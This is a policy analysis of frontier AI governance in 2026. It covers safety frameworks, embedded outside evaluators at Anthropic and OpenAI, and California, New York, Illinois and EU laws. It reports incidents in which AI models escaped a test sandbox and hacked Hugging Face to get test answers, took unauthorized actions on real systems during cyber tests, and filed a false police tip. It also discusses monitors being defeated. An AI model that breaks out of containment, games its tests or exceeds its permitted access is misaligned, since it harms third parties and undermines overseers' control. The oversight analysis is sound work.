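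Anthropic had also separated its most detailed promises from its legal duties. Just before California's law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher's article includes no reply from Anthropic on this point.

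OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said that framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Both companies may sincerely intend to do more than the law demands, but a law that punishes a company for breaking its own written promises gives it a reason to put fewer of them in the legal document. Separate documents let a company keep an ambitious policy without being legally liable for all of it.

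### What an auditor could catch

Gallagher groups the OpenAI and Google cases as evasion, but for an auditor it is more useful to distinguish between rules too vague to break, rules a company broke, and rules a company rewrote. The OpenAI dispute is mainly about a vague rule. xAI apparently broke its rule, and Google may have broken its own. Anthropic rewrote its rule.

| Dispute | What an auditor could check | What would remain unsettled |
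|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | How widely staff used the model, which safeguards were running, and how OpenAI interpreted the clause before release | Which interpretation is correct, if the company had never settled on one |
| Google's Deep Think | Which model was running, and when Google tested it | Whether the tests were good enough |
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 | Whether anyone approved an exemption before release, and why | Whether a 50 percent limit makes sense |
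| Anthropic's version 3.0 | Whether Anthropic followed the old policy until it changed | Whether it should have been free to change it |

An auditor with access to internal records would be most useful in the Google case, where a few dates and test results could resolve most of the dispute. xAI published both the limit and the score, so outsiders hardly need an auditor to find the discrepancy. Enforcement in that case would require someone with the authority to reject the company's explanation or delay the release.

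An auditor can decline to certify compliance with a vague rule, which may push the company to write a clearer one. But an auditor whom the company hires and can replace may accept a convenient interpretation. Auditors would find rewriting even harder to catch, because a company that openly changes its policy and then follows the new version hasn't violated it. Gallagher expects Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance document because the document is so easy to satisfy. Preventing a company from weakening its own rules would require a minimum standard written by someone else, or at least a limit on how and when the company can change its rules.

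An auditor could do more about the pressure Karnofsky described by repeating a company's tests instead of only reading its records. Even complete and honest records may describe an evaluation that was too easy to reveal a dangerous ability.

### OpenAI's pause and its rule on Critical models

The August 2026 pause at OpenAI is the best-documented case of a company slowing down, and it can be checked against a written rule. If a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

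The argument over that rule began in July, after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to their test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes several critics who thought the incident met the definition of Critical. OpenAI did not say directly whether it did, but promised a technical report after a review.

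Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading favored the critics but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. One way a model can reach the threshold is to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have included the most serious type. The other way is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. That definition has no minimum severity, but people can still disagree about what counts as new or well defended.

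OpenAI decided on August 7 that a different model, Astra, might be Critical. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had placed a model at that level. Between those dates, the two-week pause and the hold on OpenAI's largest training run slowed development but did not stop it. Many projects involving Astra had to wait for more secure systems, but OpenAI let some of the model's training and evaluation continue where the new security requirements had been met.

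It is unclear whether this complied with the rule. In August OpenAI had said only that Astra "may" be Critical, so it could argue that the duty to halt had not yet begun. It could also argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards, since the rule does not explicitly require all of them to be working before development resumes. A critic could answer that the Hugging Face attack should have triggered a halt in July. OpenAI decides each of these points itself unless someone else has the power to do so.

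OpenAI reported that its restraint still brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how, by October 23, the company was resuming frontier training with stronger defenses. OpenAI had used its own models to attack those defenses, and the models had found new routes to the internet and ways out of hardened virtual machines. A company less willing to test itself could have left these faults in place.

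According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The new rules could be stricter, because some of the August safeguards went further than the existing text. But OpenAI would also be changing its most demanding rule just as it began to apply.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

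Anthropic slowed down later in the year, though no incident had forced it to. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks. It wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and it continued research on a smaller scale.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delayed pretraining. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could be very inaccurate. It also leaves out any benefit from better security, which could matter more than the delay itself.

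Anthropic chose this delay nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause, so a company can hold back without a binding promise. But competitors could not have counted on the delay, and nobody outside Anthropic could have required it.

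## What outside inspectors have found inside the labs

Outsiders used to test AI models mostly by sending requests to a nearly finished model shortly before its release. In 2026 several companies began letting small outside teams read internal records and talk to staff. These teams have found faults that nobody could have found from public documents, and they have published criticism of the companies. They have also depended on those companies for access and, in some cases, for permission to publish.

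### What an inspector needs

A company has good reasons to leave some details out of its safety reports, because a full account of its monitoring could help someone evade it and facts about training could help a competitor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that openness alone therefore cannot earn the public's trust. They propose auditors who read the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, much as financial auditors do. These auditors would examine the inner workings of models, the training process, computing use and the records of safety decisions. They would also interview staff, who can explain a gap in a log or mention a problem nobody wrote down.

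Inspectors need access to unreleased models because a model can do harm long before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during development, so testing the finished product could not have caught the problem, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for signs that they are secretly working against their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, a good monitoring system helps little if it covers only some of the places where staff run the model.

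Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information supplied by the company | Properties of a particular AI system | The best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
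| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions | Risks across the full range of the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose a company that is trying to deceive the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Therefore, no auditor could have certified in January that a leading AI company was hiding nothing important. The scale also shows that two audits with the same favorable conclusion can deserve very different amounts of confidence.

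### METR's first inspections

For the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The access included the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

In March, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer). The assessor had access similar to an employee's and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. That one person found these vulnerabilities in three weeks suggests that the company's own checks had missed problems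 a fresh examiner could find quickly, but it does not show how many remain.

METR also reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports. In February, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion in May but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model, and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it.

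### The October review of misalignment risk

Anthropic's next report covered its models as of July 15, 2026, and made the broader claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic offered METR employee-like access. Under the older terms, Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after receiving the company's comments but did not change any conclusion.

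The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that they were probably not severely misaligned, and that Anthropic's precautions would probably prevent much of the possible harm. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Those limits weaken as models improve, so METR's agreement about the July models offers little reassurance about their successors.

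The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. These led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR the examples and letting it publish this criticism. But the public still cannot see the examples, so it cannot judge how serious the weakness was.

### The November reports and the redacted evidence

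METR had much more access when it next assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

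METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The result depended on choices in the analysis. For example, including models from other developers lowered the main test-score estimate from 1.9 to 1.4.

Readers can examine that part of the reasoning, but not most of the rest. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who worries about an AI race. METR could still publish its main conclusions and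 describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but the public had to trust METR that the conclusions were sound, much as it had previously had to trust Anthropic.

On the same day, METR published a second review of the August Risk Report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. When a framework's promises depend on a threshold, a disagreement about whether a model has crossed it can determine what the company has to do.

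METR could compare the public Risk Report with the private one, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. The public version acknowledged that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close that estimate was to two or how uncertain it was.

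### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have office space, company laptops and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them. The company compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. The daily work may be similar, but a bank examiner represents a government agency, and the bank cannot send them away.

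Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's publications but can still require redactions within narrow categories set in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a news report in Ukrainian, lists examples including customer data, communications with lawyers and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR began that assessment two months before the announcement, so its later reports will be a better test of whether the new categories are as narrow as Anthropic suggests.

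OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies the behavior of AI models, while Goodfire is a company that studies their inner workings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with two of OpenAI's agreements, as the companies and the assessors describe them.

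| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited to agreed questions | A handful of models and selected tests and records |
| Limits on publishing | No veto by Anthropic | Information from staff conversations needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
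| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to discuss redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | Transluce can disclose whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

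Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six who will look for signs that OpenAI's models try to subvert human control. If an engineer tells the team that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds other evidence. This rule on staff conversations protects OpenAI against rumors and mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over what interviews can reveal. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

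Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval before they start, and OpenAI decides whether they get any further access they request. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is also banned from publishing results about internal-only models, which is more restrictive because the Hugging Face incident began with models under development. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An independent committee could act on them, but the public would not know which findings it ignored.

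OpenAI's agreements also fall short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them a retreat from the pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

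Of the other two assessors, METR will search for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. Goodfire's work may improve OpenAI's models but is not much of an independent check.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish, so the term "independent evaluator" can mean different things even within one company.

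### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. On October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

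The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

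Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule while telling an inspector something the inspector needed to know. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing the messages and the rules. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR five weeks later, which is some evidence that it was not trying to shut METR out. Even so, the dismissals give its remaining staff a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor. They would have less to fear under an agreement that clearly stated what they may say and protected those who followed it.

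### Who noticed when test agents acted on real systems

Several companies and a government institute learned in 2026 that AI agents had affected real people or computer systems during tests. These incidents are evidence of how well the companies monitor their own models, rather than their users.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI discovered this itself and published a report on August 4, at most about five weeks after the test. AISI says no harm resulted.

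This was fast, but AISI had helped create the problem. It had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time, and the model was running without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general releases. AISI has since changed this practice. Outside inspectors also need secure testing arrangements, or they may cause the kind of accident they are trying to prevent.

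AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, so the model's behavior was part of the problem, and fixing the internet connection in the faulty setup would not change that behavior.

Anthropic took longer to discover some of its own incidents. On July 30 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what the models did. But the search missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff identified the missing set while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for an outside review thus helped to expose an incident about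 seven months old.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first automated scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The company found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A handful of outside inspectors could not read that many transcripts, so the company has a clear advantage in this kind of search. An inspector could still check how many known incidents such a scan detects, particularly when one model reviews another's conduct.

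On October 9, Anthropic reported more cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic had a record of the model's actions, but for weeks nobody who understood their significance told the people affected. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

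OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An investigation with these limits can test parts of a company's account, but it could easily miss something the company had overlooked.

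An outsider may also interpret an incident differently from the lab. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic at first blamed its incidents mainly on the faulty test setup, not on its models' goals. It later withdrew from that position, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode, whose criticisms appear in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei acknowledged that the company could have handled the matter better. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described both a security failure and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic reached this less comfortable explanation before METR's planned independent review, so a company can correct itself, but it had already given Congress the more convenient explanation.

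### What an invited inspector can establish

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the critic SE Gyges doubts that METR can be a real check, arguing that it has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

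METR's record since then weakens part of this criticism. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic probably would not have called the company's evidence "far from adequate" or disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. But METR has agreed each time that the risk was low. That conclusion may be correct, but METR's social ties may also make it readier to accept it, and outsiders cannot tell whether they do without seeing the evidence. A second evaluator with the same access but different ties could help outsiders judge.

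Even a completely independent evaluator would have trouble measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to speak confidently of "verifying" or "auditing" this risk, because researchers have no settled way to measure it. A model may do well on alignment tests because it learned to pass them in training. Cotra therefore wants companies to make their evidence public, so that researchers can argue about it and develop better standards. An inspector's private judgment helps researchers less, particularly when the company redacts the reasons for it.

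An inspector can more easily establish whether a monitor was running, when a company tested a model, or whether an incident report left out a known case. Such facts could have settled much of the dispute over Google's Deep Think. The March pilot at Anthropic also produced a definite result, since it tested whether the assessor could get past the monitors.

When a company invites its inspectors, a published criticism is fairly strong evidence, because the company had a reason to prevent it and often some chance to. A favorable finding is weaker evidence, because the inspector may not have seen the worst material and may want to be invited back. METR's spring exercise also included only companies that agreed to take part. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which received the lowest overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, did not take part.

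A company can withdraw an inspector's invitation openly or let it lapse. If Anthropic ended METR's ongoing access, people would ask why, and the damage to its reputation might deter it. OpenAI could let a six-week pilot expire with much less embarrassment. Regulators that have begun investigating AI companies do not need an invitation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not influence decisions about development. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a route to a government body when a company fails to address a serious concern. Without such a route, METR can publish a warning but cannot make Anthropic stop using a model.

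## The first enforceable laws and their record so far

Unlike an invited inspector, a government can impose penalties. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law covering the developers of the most advanced AI models. California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The New York and Illinois laws start in 2027, so the enforcement record covers less than a year.

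| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Nearly the same developers as in California | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful models |
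| Who writes the standard | The company | The company, though a state regulator can make rules | The company | The law sets duties, and companies can follow a code of practice |
| Reporting of incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Significant safety incidents | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
| Outside check | No routine inspection | A new office in the state's financial regulator | A yearly audit by a firm the developer hires | The Commission can evaluate models |
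| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

The state laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed them as the foundation for a national standard built from state laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Few developers could afford to leave a market that large, so the three states can in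 practice set rules for the whole country.

### Rules that companies write and the state enforces

SB 53 lets each company write its own safety rules and then makes those rules binding. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects model weights and how it manages the risks of using a model internally.

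The framework needs to cover only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or escaping its developer's control.

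California does not set the thresholds or choose the safeguards. A company must describe its approach to using outside assessors but does not have to use any. Earlier proposals in California would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems, according to the law firm Steptoe, but the legislature left both out.

SB 53 therefore makes it illegal to break a promise but lets companies make weak ones. If xAI put its 50 percent limit on lying in its legal framework and then released a model that exceeded it, the state could seek a fine, but it could do nothing if the model lied 49 percent of the time. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legal document, as Anthropic did by writing a separate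 compliance framework.

SB 53 limits what developers can say about their voluntary policies. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, whether or not those statements appear in the developer's framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company could therefore lawfully drop a voluntary safeguard but might break the law if it kept claiming to use it.

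### What California learns from companies

Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a model must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company specifies. These internal-use summaries cover unreleased models, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. But the law gives the office no right to question a developer's staff or test a model.

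The duty to report accidents is narrower than it first appears. GovBuddy's text of the law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

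The Hugging Face attack caused no known deaths or injuries. Unless it caused catastrophic harm, OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell into the last category, and the company could argue that breaking into another firm's servers is different from deceiving OpenAI. An AI agent could therefore steal a hospital's records without its developer necessarily having to report it to California.

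After the attack, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The public will learn little from the reports companies file. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, combined information in annual summaries, the first of which is due in January 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report problems, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a particular company reported an incident it should have.

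The state can also learn from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list does not include outside evaluators, so the provision would not clearly protect an employee who raised a concern with METR, although other labor laws might. OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it dismissed in October centers on that kind of contact with METR.

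### The case for flexible rules

Legislators had practical reasons to leave the details to companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explains that when a technology changes this quickly, a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 relies on companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Lawmakers can then use that evidence to write better rules.

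The argument is persuasive because even the best-informed companies do not always know how to measure a danger. In February 2026, OpenAI was relying on the concept of long-range autonomy to interpret its own framework but had no definitive test for it. If California had prescribed a test a year earlier, every developer might have had to use a bad one. A company can also rewrite its framework within weeks of discovering a new kind of attack, while amending a statute usually takes much longer.

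New York Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then brought the law closer to California's. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was on the Carnegie report's advisory group, had earlier examined state transparency laws in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* He thought the vast majority of about 1,000 state AI bills were no cause for concern, and that people debating whether federal law should override state laws ought to know what those laws would do.

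Flexibility is a good reason to let companies choose their methods, but a much weaker reason to let them judge their own results. Ziosi and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify", though SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Government bodies receive reports and can go to court, but the law does not provide for anyone to examine a model. The Carnegie paper acknowledges part of this problem and recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

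Since contributing to the Carnegie report, Ball has moved to OpenAI, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic and Michael Chen to California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves do not discredit the argument, but they suggest that experts on frontier regulation with no ties to either the companies or the state may be hard to find.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's latest complaint against OpenAI tests whether California will enforce a rule that a company wrote for itself. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI is supposed to assign the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger and apply that tier's safeguards.

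OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), the safety reports for these models contained no risk tiers. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke that law at least three times in 2026. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that companies may choose their own rules but must then follow them.

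OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and given Astra a Critical rating for cyberattacks. In its view, the newer document explains how its existing practices align with legal requirements.

This defense is fairly good for cyberattacks, because the public probably learns at least as much from a Critical rating as it would from a tier. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to The Midas Project. That danger had just become prominent because OpenAI's models had escaped.

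OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish at least a summary of the results of assessments they conduct under their frameworks, so assigning the tiers privately would probably not be enough. If OpenAI never assigned them, it apparently failed to follow its framework. The allegation therefore looks strong on the public facts, though a court might accept OpenAI's view that the older assessments serve the same purpose.

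Outsiders can judge this dispute more easily than the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can check the safety reports for the tiers. The Midas Project needed no inside access to make its case, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53.

### Fines measured against revenue

SB 53's maximum fine equals about ten and a half minutes of OpenAI's revenue, which gives the company little reason to worry. That revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026), which cited The Wall Street Journal.

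| Penalty | Amount | Time needed to earn it at $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, a later violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| California, twelve violations | $12 million | 2.1 hours |
| New York before the amendment, a later violation | $30 million | 5.3 hours |
| EU, 3 percent of annual turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

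The row for twelve violations assumes that a court counted each of the four missing tiers in each of three releases as a separate violation. If the court counted each release once, the maximum would be $3 million. SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation, so the attorney general could argue for a larger number. Even so, California would need 1,500 maximum fines to match the EU's limit for a company of this size.

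New York's RAISE Act would originally have capped penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. The amendment cut those limits to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

If a company has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay the maximum penalty for breaking the rules, California's penalty would deter only violations worth less than $100,000 to the company, while the EU's would deter those worth less than $150 million.

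Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose 1 percent of one day's sales, or about $1.4 million, by delaying a release by a day. It would save money by releasing the model on time and paying California's fine, even if it were certain to be caught.

A fixed limit on fines is a larger burden for smaller developers. For a company that has just passed $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 17.5 hours of revenue. Any company would also face legal costs and bad publicity, and people suing it over an injury could cite the violation. These consequences may well deter a developer more than the fine does, but they depend on someone first establishing the violation.

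### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, relying mainly on older laws. The cover of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

Bonta alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment after removing safeguards it uses in its public products. It also allegedly failed to follow its internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled.

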